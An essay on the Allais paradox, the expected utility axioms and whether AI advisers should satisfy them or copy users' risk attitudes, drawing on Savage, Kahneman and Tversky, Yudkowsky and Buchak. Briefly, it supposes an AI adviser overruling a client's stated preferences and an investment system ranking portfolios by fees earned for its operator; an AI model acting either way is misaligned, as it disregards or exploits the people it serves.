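# Allais-type choices in humans and whether AI systems should satisfy the axioms of expected utility

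## The Allais choices and the axiom they break

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people choose in a way that conflicts with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. For decades the paradox mattered mostly to economists and philosophers, who disagreed about whether the people or the theory was wrong. It now also matters to those who build AI systems to pick investments or insurance policies for a person. They have to give the system some way of comparing gambles, deliberately or not, and that person may not compare gambles as the theory prescribes.

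Textbooks usually state Allais's problems in dollars. The first is a choice between:

- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing

The second is a choice between:

- 2A: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

People often choose 1A in the first problem and 2B in the second. Option 1B carries a small risk of winning nothing, while 1A guarantees $1 million. In the second problem, the chooser will probably win nothing either way, and the difference between an 11% and a 10% chance seems trivial compared with the difference between $1 million and $5 million. Neither choice is odd on its own. Option 1B pays more on average ($1.39 million), but many sensible people would give up some average payoff for a guaranteed million. The choices conflict with the theory only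 when the same person makes both.

### The axioms and the theorem

A lottery, in decision theory, is a list of possible prizes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability, where a utility is a number that represents how good the prize is for the agent. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent's preferences between lotteries take this form exactly when they meet a few conditions, which decision theorists call the vNM axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four:

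- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds a first lottery at least as good as a second, and the second at least as good as a third, then the agent finds the first at least as good as the third.
- Continuity: if one lottery lies between two others in the agent's ranking, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as the one in between.
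- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the agent prefers.

The theorem then runs as follows. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the possible prizes. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent finds a lottery with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ at least as good as one with probabilities q₁, …, qₙ exactly when

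p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ).

The preferences determine the function u except for the choice of zero and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The theorem concerns only the pattern of preferences and does not require the agent to calculate anything.

The proof is constructive, and a small version with Allais's prizes shows the role of independence. In this example, winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $5 million has a utility of 1. By continuity, there is some chance of winning $5 million (and nothing otherwise) that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure $1 million. If that chance is 80%, the utility of $1 million is 0.8. By independence, replacing a $1 million prize in any lottery with an 80% chance of $5 million doesn't change the agent's ranking. Every lottery then reduces to a single chance of winning $5 million, and the agent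 prefers the lottery with the larger chance. Option 1B reduces to 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.10 = 0.812, slightly better than the 0.8 of option 1A. Option 2A reduces to 0.11 × 0.8 = 0.088, which is worse than the 0.10 of option 2B. This agent therefore takes the riskier option both times.

The list of four axioms was drawn up later. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own axioms, reproduced in *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014), contain no separate independence condition. According to *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019), independence emerged only gradually in the post-war years, as other theorists reworked the system. By 1952 the defence of expected utility rested on independence, the axiom that Allais attacked.

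### Why no utilities fit the common choices

Suppose an agent prefers 1A to 1B and also maximises expected utility. Then

u($1m) > 0.89 u($1m) + 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides gives

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

If the agent also prefers 2B to 2A, then

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

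0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

The two results contradict each other. The argument does not depend on how much the agent values money, so no assignment of utilities to the three prizes can yield both choices.

An 89% chance of some outcome dropped out each time, and a table shows why. Each gamble can be settled by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
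|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| 2A | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each problem, tickets 1 to 89 pay the same whichever option the agent picks. On the other eleven tickets, 1A is identical to 2A and 1B is identical to 2B. Under independence, the shared 89% should not affect the choice, so an agent should take either both A options or both B options. Someone who takes 1A and 2B has switched from A to B because of a prize that the choice could not affect. Theorists call this the common-consequence form because the two problems differ only in what their options share.

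Mongin points out that this reasoning takes a step for granted. To apply independence, we must treat option 1B as a two-stage lottery: an 89% chance of $1 million, and an 11% chance of a further gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11. Most theorists assume that an agent regards the one-stage and two-stage versions as equivalent. Real people might not, in which case their choices could violate that assumption without violating independence. We can't tell from the choices alone which assumption failed. Most decision theorists have blamed independence, partly, Mongin observes, because rival theories are easier to work out mathematically if they keep the other assumption.

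### The common-ratio form

Allais also devised a second type of problem, the common-ratio problem, which later writers simplified. It consists of two choices. The first is between a smaller prize x with probability p and a larger prize y with a lower probability q. The second offers the same prizes but multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, such as one quarter. The Allais-type pattern is to prefer the smaller, more likely prize in the first choice and the larger prize in the second.

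Expected utility theory rules out this pair of choices. With the utility of nothing set at 0, preferring the smaller prize in the first problem means that p·u(x) > q·u(y). The second problem multiplies both sides by one quarter, which cannot reverse the inequality. It does this by mixing each of the original lotteries with a 75% chance of nothing, and the independence axiom implies that such mixing does not change the preference.

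### Kahneman and Tversky's results

The best-known measurements come from *Prospect Theory* (1979), in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked respondents to make hypothetical choices in both forms of the problem. The sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month.

| Problem | Safer option | Riskier option | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
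| Common consequence, first choice | 2,400 for certain (82% chose it) | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing (18%) | 72 |
| Common consequence, second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 (17%) | 33% chance of 2,500 (83%) | 72 |
| Common ratio, first choice | 3,000 for certain (80%) | 80% chance of 4,000 (20%) | 95 |
| Common ratio, second choice | 25% chance of 3,000 (35%) | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) | 95 |

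In each form, the majority choice switched from the safer option to the riskier one. This alone does not prove that individuals contradicted themselves, since different people might have made up each majority. The relevant measure is the share who made both choices, which Kahneman and Tversky put at 61% for the common-consequence pair. That figure is slightly puzzling, because if the same 72 people had answered both problems, majorities of 82% and 83% would have to overlap in at least 65% of them. Perhaps some respondents answered only one of the two. In the common-ratio pair, too, more than half of the respondents violated the theory.

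The rate at which people break independence varies between studies, so Kahneman and Tversky's 61% can't be treated as a general rate. Mongin compares five small studies from 1968 to 1979. Theirs has the highest rate, which he attributes to their skilful choice of numbers, and the other four range from 27% to 42%. Allais's own 1952 questionnaire produced 46%. Rates for the common-ratio form tend to be higher. The pattern is therefore widespread but not universal, and its frequency depends a good deal on the prizes and probabilities the experimenter picks.

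Careless answering doesn't fully explain the pattern, however. People who answered at random would choose 1B and 2A about as often as 1A and 2B, but most people who violate the theory in Allais's problem choose 1A, the certain prize, and 2B, the chance at the larger prize. The pattern also appears when no prize is certain. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, yet most preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. In both problems, the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one.

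### Risk aversion is a different matter

Expected utility theory allows for caution, though people who first meet the Allais paradox sometimes conclude that it doesn't. Given a choice between $40 for certain and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, many people would prefer the $40. The flip is worth $50 on average, so a risk-neutral agent, who ranks gambles only by their average payoff, would take it. People who prefer the $40 are risk-averse, and the theory can accommodate them because each extra dollar may add less utility than the one before. The first $40 can therefore add more to a person's life than the next $60.

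Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the dollars won. The sure $40 has a utility of about 6.3 and the flip has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the person takes the $40. They would take any sure amount above $25 over the flip, since the square root of 25 is 5. Economists call that $25 the certainty equivalent of the flip. A person willing to give up half the average payoff to avoid a coin toss is strongly risk-averse by most standards, but these choices satisfy all four axioms.

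If the chances of winning are cut to a tenth, the choice is between a 10% chance of $40 and a 5% chance of $100. The square-root agent values these at about 0.63 and 0.5, so it still prefers the 10% chance of $40. Every expected-utility maximiser who took the sure $40 must do the same, whatever the shape of the utility function. Someone who takes the sure $40 but then prefers the 5% chance of $100 has made the common-ratio choices on a small scale, and diminishing utility cannot explain them.

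The same holds for the original problems. If the utility of winning nothing is set at 0, an expected-utility maximiser takes both A options when $1 million has more than 10/11 of the utility of $5 million, and both B options when it has less. Greater caution can switch an agent from both B options to both A options, but it cannot make the agent take 1A and 2B.

It is still somewhat unsatisfying to attribute all caution to the diminishing utility of money. Schwarz's *Risk*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, points out that the two seem to have little to do with each other. Someone might love the thrill of a gamble even though they get less out of each extra pound, or dislike taking chances even though they value every pound equally. One natural reading of the choice of 1A and 2B is that people are averse to risk itself. The central philosophical dispute about the paradox is whether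 a rational agent may have such an aversion in addition to any diminishing utility.

### Describing, judging and building

The percentages above cannot settle that dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes the descriptive study of the choices people are disposed to make from the normative study of the choices they ought to be disposed to make. Kahneman and Tversky's findings are strong evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose, but they leave open whether the majority were mistaken. A convincing argument that rational agents satisfy independence would also not change what people do when offered a sure million.

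Advising someone, or building something that will choose for them, is a further task, which decision analysts call prescriptive. A financial adviser has to find out what the client wants, have some view of what good decisions look like, and decide what to do when the two conflict, as when a client accepts independence in the abstract but insists on 1A and 2B. The designer of an AI system faces the same difficulty, but usually has to choose a policy in advance for many users at once.

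The distinction between describing choices and judging them is central to the history of the paradox. From 12 to 17 May 1952, the French national research centre, the CNRS, hosted a conference in Paris on the theory of risk in economics. Its proceedings, which Mongin has studied in detail, record a clash between an "American school", led by the statistician Leonard Savage and the economist Paul Samuelson, and an opposition of three Frenchmen, Allais, Massé and Morlat. Samuelson had only recently accepted expected utility, and Moscati (2016), in *Retrospectives*, writes that he was at first a severe critic of it.

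The two camps hardly disagreed about whether expected utility theory describes how people actually choose. The economist Jacob Marschak told the meeting that the theory was "too rigid" to describe behaviour, and Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" for explaining what real people do, but both defended it as a standard of rational choice. Allais willingly debated it on those terms, saying that the only problem worth discussing was whether a rational man should follow the theory.

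The choices do not appear in the discussions at the conference, although many accounts say Allais presented them there. He seems to have put them to Savage privately that week, over lunch according to Heukelom's *Maurice Allais, Jimmie Savage and the Allais paradox* (2013), and Savage's answers violated his own theory. Allais wrote the problems up that summer and published them the following year. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs; Heukelom estimates that the smaller was worth about $285,000 at the exchange rate Savage used. Allais offered the choices as ones that a prudent and reasonable person could make. Treating them purely as evidence about human behaviour became common much later; Mongin dates this change to Kahneman and Tversky's paper.

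### The design question

If an AI system acts for someone who would choose 1A and 2B, its designer has to decide whether it should make the same choices, and people have given four answers.

One view is that an AI system should satisfy the axioms even where its users do not, because the Allais pattern is an error that a good agent would avoid. *The Allais Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is an early statement of this view by a writer on AI risk. A second view is that a system acting for people should choose as they would, Allais pattern included, because the designer has no business correcting their attitude to risk. A third view is that the conflict arises because the prizes are described in too little detail. On this view, winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than simply winning nothing, and the choices can satisfy the axioms once the system counts regret or the loss of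 certainty as part of the outcome. A fourth view is that the designer should give the system whichever attitude to risk would make it safe, whether or not any of its users share that attitude.

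## The case for AI systems that satisfy the axioms

An AI system that overrules its users' Allais choices is easier to defend if the users would overrule those choices themselves after some thought. The most famous person to do so is Savage, the statistician whose answers over lunch in Paris violated his own theory. In *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), Savage (1972) admits that he immediately chose 1A and 2B and still felt drawn to both, then explains why he gave up 2B.

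### The hundred tickets

The comparison by numbered tickets comes from Savage, who kept Allais's probabilities but used prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1B | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| 2A | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

Options A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and each option's payouts on those tickets are the same in both problems. Savage therefore asked himself whether he would trade an outright gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He would not, so he kept 1A and switched from 2B to 2A.

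Savage thought that reducing the two choices to a single question had some claim to objectivity, but his answer to that question was a matter of "purely personal taste", and a bolder person could have settled on 1B and 2B. An AI system could follow the same division. The designer would require only that the two choices be consistent with each other, and the user's attitude to risk would determine which pair the system chose.

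Savage accepted that a preference cannot be mistaken in one sense, but argued that it can in another. His example was a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the bill to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling. Then the man realises that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it. The price of the car made the price of the radio look small, although it doesn't affect what the radio is worth to him. Similarly, an extra 1% chance of winning nothing seems trifling when the chance is already 89%, but alarming when it would otherwise be zero.

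The comparison works only if the shared tickets are irrelevant. Samuelson argued at the Paris conference that they are. In Mongin's reconstruction, he reasoned that if the draw lands on a shared ticket, both options give the same result, and if it lands elsewhere, the shared tickets no longer matter. Allais replied that this treats the gamble as though some of the draw had already happened. Someone choosing beforehand may care about how the possible prizes combine. For instance, Option 1A guarantees a win, which nobody could tell from any one ticket. Savage's table makes the shared tickets easy to see but gives no independent reason to ignore them.

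Mongin also discusses an objection that the economist Ole Hagen raised in 1972. Allais's problems specify only probabilities, and Savage decided which tickets would carry which prizes. If we move the ten winning tickets of 2B from 2–11 to 91–100, 2B still offers a 10% chance of $2.5 million, but crossing out the tickets that pay the same under both options no longer reduces the two problems to the same choice. Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious on these grounds, which seems too harsh. A system that ranks gambles only by their prizes and probabilities has to rank 2B the same wherever the winning tickets are, so Savage may use whichever arrangement makes the comparison easiest. Hagen's objection does show that Savage's argument depends on the extra assumption that only prizes and probabilities matter. Someone who cares what their ticket would have paid under the other option could reject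 that assumption.

Savage conceded that anyone who, after thorough deliberation, still held preferences that conflicted with the principle would have to abandon or modify it, just as Daniel Bernoulli had abandoned average winnings in favour of utility. A designer who relies on Savage therefore assumes that most users would revise their preferences on reflection, as he did. Experiments in which people read his argument give that assumption only mixed support.

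### Choosing on someone else's behalf

Yudkowsky puts less trust in first reactions than Savage did. In *The Allais Paradox*, he argues that intuitions are direct evidence about how human minds work and only indirect evidence about which strategies are wise. His version of the problem has two choices. The first is between a certain $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and the second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. In a follow-up post, *Allais Malaise*, he does not object to someone taking the safer option both times because they need $24,000 for a lifesaving operation.

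Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a percentage point of probability is worth more when it makes an outcome certain. In his example, someone dying of thirst with one dollar left can pay 90 cents at a vending machine that always works or 75 cents at one that works 99% of the time. He argues that if the extra reliability is worth 15 cents there, it is also worth 15 cents when the machines work 75% and 74% of the time. One reader pointed out that the 15 cents matters only to someone who survives to spend it, so the cost is slightly lower at the lower odds. This correction helps Yudkowsky's case, because it makes paying for the step from 74% to 75% the better bargain.

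The argument is stronger when the chooser and the beneficiary are different people. *Zut Allais!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) replaces the $24,000 with 24,000 lives. Suppose an AI system planning a rescue can either save 24,000 people for certain or take a 33/34 chance of saving 27,000 and otherwise save nobody. Choosing certainty is defensible. But if the system then prefers a 33% chance of saving 27,000 to a 34% chance of saving 24,000, it has treated the additional 3,000 lives as too few to justify the risk in the first case and enough to justify it in the second. The main difference between the cases is the relief of knowing that the rescue will work, which the operators feel and which does nothing for the people in danger. In Yudkowsky's version, the chooser also sacrifices lives to switch between the options and back, which is a form of money pump, but the point about whose feelings count does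 not depend on that.

People's preference for certainty also depends on wording. In an example Yudkowsky describes, people usually prefer a certain $400 to an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $300. When told to imagine that they are $500 richer and must either lose $100 for certain or take a 20% chance of losing $200, they usually gamble. The final sums and probabilities are the same in both versions. An AI system built to respect its user's preference for certainty would need some way to decide which of the two choices reflects what the user wants.

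The case is weaker when users are spending their own money, because they then feel the relief as well as bear the cost. *Risk* says there is "nothing incoherent about a desire for predictability". Yudkowsky concedes, rather scornfully, that if someone cares most about feeling good about a decision, any decision that feels good is the right one. This matters for an AI adviser because some of its users may care about more than the money.

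Certainty can have practical uses too. In a reply to readers, Yudkowsky describes someone who knows they will receive $24,000 in five years and can therefore borrow $18,000 today. The loan would be much riskier if they had only a chance of receiving the money. He calls such opportunities to plan ahead by far the strongest argument he can think of for treating the Allais pattern as reasonable. An adviser that maximises expected utility can take these opportunities into account, but only if its model includes what the user might do between the choice and the payment. If the model includes only the final sums, the adviser may treat a sensible preference as a mistake.

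### Removing the distortions

An AI adviser that chooses for a user by expected utility needs to know that user's utility function. It can ask the user about gambles to estimate the function, but the answers may violate the axioms. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) propose a way to handle this problem in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*. They note that decision analysts traditionally assume expected utility both when they calculate the best decision and when they infer a client's utilities from the client's answers.

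Analysts can measure a client's utilities in several ways. In the certainty-equivalence method, they describe a gamble and ask what sure sum the client would value equally. In the probability-equivalence method, they name a sure sum and ask what chance of winning the larger prize would make a gamble equally attractive. Both methods should yield the same utilities if the client maximises expected utility, but they give systematically different results.

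Bleichrodt and colleagues use expected utility to advise a client but interpret the client's answers with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive account of choice. In that theory, people transform the probabilities they are told and give losses more weight than equal gains. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using existing estimates of both effects to remove them from the client's answers, then recommending whatever maximises expected utility with the corrected utilities. In an experiment, the corrections eliminated the discrepancies between the two methods.

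An invented client shows how this works, leaving losses aside. Tversky and Kahneman's later work describes the weight that people give to a probability p of winning a prize with the curve

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is about 0.61. On this curve, a 10% chance has a weight of 0.19, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42 and certainty has a weight of 1. The client tells her AI adviser that a 10% chance of $100,000 is as good as a sure $19,000, and that a 50% chance is as good as a sure $42,000. The adviser can read those answers in two ways:

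| Sum | Utility if the answers are taken at face value | Utility after correction |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $19,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| $42,000 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| $100,000 | 1 | 1 |

At face value, the first $19,000 adds 0.10 to her utility and the next $23,000 adds 0.40. Each dollar in the middle range would matter more than three times as much to her as each dollar below it. That is an odd way to value money unless she has a particular expense in mind. After the correction, her utility is proportional to the sum, so the adviser should rank gambles in this range by their average payoff.

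If she also values small sums in proportion to their size, the client makes Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices (here in dollars). An 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,400 to her, so she takes a sure $3,000. When both chances are cut to a quarter of their original size, she values a 25% chance of $3,000 at about $870 and a 20% chance of $4,000 at about $1,040, so she switches to the larger prize. Her adviser chooses the chance of $4,000 both times.

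Savage resolved his own conflict the opposite way, by becoming more cautious in the second problem. He relied on his own preferences, whereas this adviser relies on a curve that psychologists fitted to other people's answers.

The correction might save the client from a bad purchase. She would pay $15,000 for a 10% chance of $100,000, and the adviser would refuse because the chance is worth $10,000 on average. But the adviser would also turn down a sure $42,000 for a 45% chance of $100,000, even though she has told it that a 50% chance is only as good to her as the $42,000. If she then wins nothing, she will have some reason to complain that the adviser ignored her.

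Other measurements suggest that the weighting is a stable feature of people's answers. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) measured utilities with five methods and found clear violations of expected utility. Prospect theory fit the data best of the theories considered. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) found that risky choices implied inconsistent utilities under expected utility but one consistent scale under prospect theory. These results make it plausible that an analyst can separate how people weight probabilities from how much they value money. They do not establish that the weighting is a mistake, because someone who cared about security for its own sake could give answers that fit the same curve. Correcting for the weighting would then remove something that mattered to them.

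Conversation could help to tell the difference. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrected utilities only when interactive sessions to deal with the biases are not possible. An AI adviser can usually hold such a session. It could show the client what her two answers imply, reword the gambles and see which preferences she keeps. She might lose her enthusiasm for the 10% chance but still insist on the $42,000. A system that makes thousands of small decisions in the background cannot ask about each one, so the case for a standard correction is stronger there. Even then, its designer could ask the user about a few representative gambles at the start.

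### Inspection and prediction

The axioms have practical advantages for a designer who finds the philosophical arguments inconclusive. If a system chooses by an explicit utility function, an auditor can work out its attitude to risk from that function. For example, if the function were the square root of wealth, the auditor could calculate how much average payoff the system would give up to avoid any given gamble, and could change the function if that amount seemed too large.

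However, a system can satisfy the axioms without giving the auditor a utility function to read. An agent can satisfy them without calculating anything, much as people in an example from *The Bayesian Mindset* eat as if they were counting the calories in each bite. A neural network could pass every test of independence without containing a utility function that anyone could find. So even if capable AI systems become coherent whatever their designers do, as some writers expect, the auditor can rely on having a function to inspect only if someone builds the system around an explicit one.

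The axioms also make a system's behaviour easier to predict. With Allais's three prizes, an expected-utility maximiser's ranking of all gambles over them depends on one number, the utility of $1 million relative to the other two prizes. With ten prizes, eight such numbers are enough. A designer who knows these numbers can work out how the system will choose between gambles that nobody has tested, provided they involve only those prizes. A designer who has measured utilities only up to $100,000 cannot work out from them how the system should treat $10 million.

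A rule that combined utilities with an explicit weighting curve would offer many of the same benefits. An auditor would have one more function to estimate, but could inspect both parts and use them to predict choices. However, the system could no longer ignore what its options share, as Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100. It would have to keep track of the whole gamble when deciding about a part of it, which could be a considerable drawback for a system that breaks large problems into smaller ones.

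None of these advantages makes the utility function a good one. An investment system that ranked portfolios by the expected fees they earned for its operator would satisfy all four axioms and be very easy to predict. Inspection would help, because an auditor could see that the function counted fees and left out the client's wealth. Defenders of the axioms can accept this, since they need only claim that a system with good aims will serve those aims better if its choices are consistent. But a designer with limited time should probably check the aims first, because a utility function that counts the wrong thing can distort every choice the system makes, while copying a client's Allais choices may somewhat lower the client's average payoff when a sure payoff is available.

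## The case for AI systems that choose as their users would

An adviser that corrects its client's Allais choices treats them as errors. Allais thought a rational person could make them after careful reflection. If he was right, the adviser is replacing the client's reasonable attitude to risk with another that the client does not share.

### Allais's argument

Mongin reconstructs Allais's argument from his 1953 article. Allais first sets real behaviour aside, since both camps in Paris agreed that expected utility theory describes it badly. He then observes that a list of axioms cannot settle how a rational person should choose, because anyone who doubts the theory can ask the same question about the axioms. He proposes a weaker definition of rationality with three requirements:

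- The person can put the options in a consistent order.
- The person uses objective probabilities where they are available.
- If one gamble gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level, the person prefers it.

Someone who chooses 1A and 2B can meet all three requirements. The last one does not settle either choice, because in both problems A gives the better chance of winning at least $1 million and B gives the better chance of winning $5 million. Independence is an additional requirement, and Allais thought his opponents had no right to include it in the definition of "rational".

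Allais's opponents could reply that his definition of rationality is as arbitrary as theirs. Mongin conjectures that Allais expected this reply and devised his problems to meet it. Allais proposed to look at how people whom everyone considers rational actually choose, instead of defining rationality in the abstract. He called this the "experimental definition of rationality". His way of finding such people was crude, since he mostly asked decision theorists and his own engineering students.

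Allais gave two reasons for the choices. A very prudent person may want the guaranteed million in the first problem, but choose the higher average payoff in the second, where nothing is guaranteed. He also argued that nobody can value the chances within a gamble separately, because they complement one another. The tickets in option 1A, for example, together guarantee the million. Mongin finds this second reason less natural but more general. It could also explain choices in which no prize is certain, where Kahneman and Tversky found a similar pattern.

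Mongin thinks these reasons support only the weak conclusion that a rational person may depart from expected utility. Consistency neither requires nor forbids caring about certainty, and the same is true of getting less out of each extra dollar. Allais was tempted by the stronger conclusion that some people would be irrational to follow the theory, but that would require showing that their principles rule out following it. The weak conclusion is enough for a designer who wants to defer to users, because if the user's choices are permissible, the adviser has no error to correct.

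Mongin also reads Allais as offering an account of what makes a person, rather than a choice, rational. On this account, rational people choose by general rules that they have thought about and are prepared to defend. Someone who picked 1A and 2B might therefore be rational if they followed a stable rule, but not if they picked on a whim.

### Buchak's rule

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes such a rule in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. She begins with two people who prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can explain both preferences only by assuming that extra money matters less and less to each person. Buchak thinks this misdescribes Bob, because his reason concerns the gamble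 as a whole, not the value of any particular sum.

Her rule starts from another way of writing expected utility. The coin flip is worth

u($0) + 0.5 × [u($100) − u($0)].

The expected utility of a gamble with two possible outcomes is the utility of the worse outcome, plus the difference in utility between the two multiplied by the probability p of the better one. Buchak replaces p with a weight r(p), where the function r describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1.

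Suppose that r(p) = p² and that Bob's utility is simply the number of dollars. A 50% chance of an improvement has a weight of 0.25, so the flip is worth $25 to him. The square-root agent described earlier also values this flip at $25, but the two disagree about a flip between $100 and $200. The square-root agent values it at about $146, because the difference between the prizes matters less to someone who is sure of the first $100. Bob values it at $125, because he still gives the second $100 a weight of 0.25.

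For a gamble with more outcomes, the rule ranks them from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. If Pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better, the risk-weighted expected utility of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The rule weights each step up from the worst outcome by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) points out that expected utility is the special case r(p) = p, so the rule permits every preference that the standard theory does. A function such as the square root of p, which gives improvements more weight than their probability, describes someone who seeks risk.

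Allais's problems are a good test. Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, and that r(p) = p² again. Option 1A is certain to yield a utility of 1. Option 1B has a 99% chance of yielding at least 1 and a 10% chance of yielding a further 1, so it scores 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901.

| Option | Chance of at least $1 million | Chance of $5 million | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
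|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 99% | 10% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 2A | 11% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| 2B | 10% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose 1B and 2B. An agent following Buchak's rule would choose 1A and 2B, using the same utilities and the same function r in both problems.

In both problems, switching from A to B gains a 10% chance of the larger prize, which adds 0.01 to the score, but lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. That point is worth 0.0199 when the chance falls from 100% to 99%, but only 0.0021 when it falls from 11% to 10%. Yudkowsky assumed in his argument about the vending machines that a percentage point is worth the same whatever the starting chance, and Buchak rejects this assumption. Her rule still gives certainty no special status, because with r(p) = p², each percentage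 point from 0% to 100% is worth slightly more than the one before.

Squaring the probabilities does not produce every Allais-type choice. In the common-ratio problem, dividing both probabilities by four divides both squared weights by sixteen, so the preference cannot change. It can change if the weight r(p) is instead the average of p and p². With utility proportional to money, a sure 3,000 then beats an 80% chance of 4,000 (worth 2,880), but a 20% chance of 4,000 (480) beats a 25% chance of 3,000 (about 469). A designer who wants to copy a particular user's choices therefore has to find out the shape of that user's r, and a rough measure of the user's caution is not enough to determine it.

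### An attitude or a mistake

Buchak treats these weights as part of the person's strategy for achieving their aims, although they look like distorted probabilities and the adviser in the previous section removed very similar weights from its client's answers. In her view, decision theory is about choosing means to ends, which requires a person to make three judgements: how much they value each possible outcome, how likely each action is to bring it about, and how far to accept a risk of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. Two people could agree completely on the first two and still differ on the third, because one would rather secure a decent outcome and the other would rather keep a chance of an excellent one.

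On this account, expected utility theory requires everyone to answer the third question the same way, by taking whatever is best on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this rule the theory's "aggregation norm", as distinct from its utilities and probabilities. Buchak allows that there may be good arguments for the norm, but she thinks that anyone who criticizes people for rejecting it must first understand what those people are doing.

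The arithmetic supports her claim that r is not a belief. In option 1B, the 1% chance of winning nothing effectively has a weight of 1 − 0.9801, or about 2%. If the same 1% chance brought the best prize in a gamble, its weight would be 0.01², or 0.01%. No single estimate of how likely that outcome is could produce both weights. Someone who chooses this way can state the odds correctly and would learn nothing from watching a thousand draws.

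A result by the economist Matthew Rabin, which Buchak discusses, gives another reason to separate caution from the value of money. Suppose a person would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor they were. If they maximise expected utility and no extra dollar is worth more to them than the one before, they must also turn down a flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, even a billion dollars. Hardly anyone would do that. Bob, with his squared probabilities, also refuses the small flip, but he accepts the larger one once the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

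Some users who make the Allais choices may not have such an attitude and may instead have misread the problem or reacted to its wording. But the rule shows that the choices can come from a coherent policy, which is enough to shift some of the burden of proof onto an adviser who wants to correct them.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, doubt that Buchak's rule can handle Allais's problems once the outcomes are whole futures and not just sums of money. Even someone who wins the sure million faces an uncertain life afterwards, so option 1A is a gamble too. They find that, on one natural way of filling in the details, Buchak's model is risk-seeking in these problems. A designer who gave an AI system this rule would have to decide how much of the user's life to include in each calculation. That decision also matters when a system makes many small choices in a row.

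### Proxy agents

Even if a user's attitude to risk is reasonable, it does not follow that an AI system should adopt it. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) examine whether it should in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three linked papers that OpenAI helped to fund. The papers concern AI agents that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, such as investing money or booking travel.

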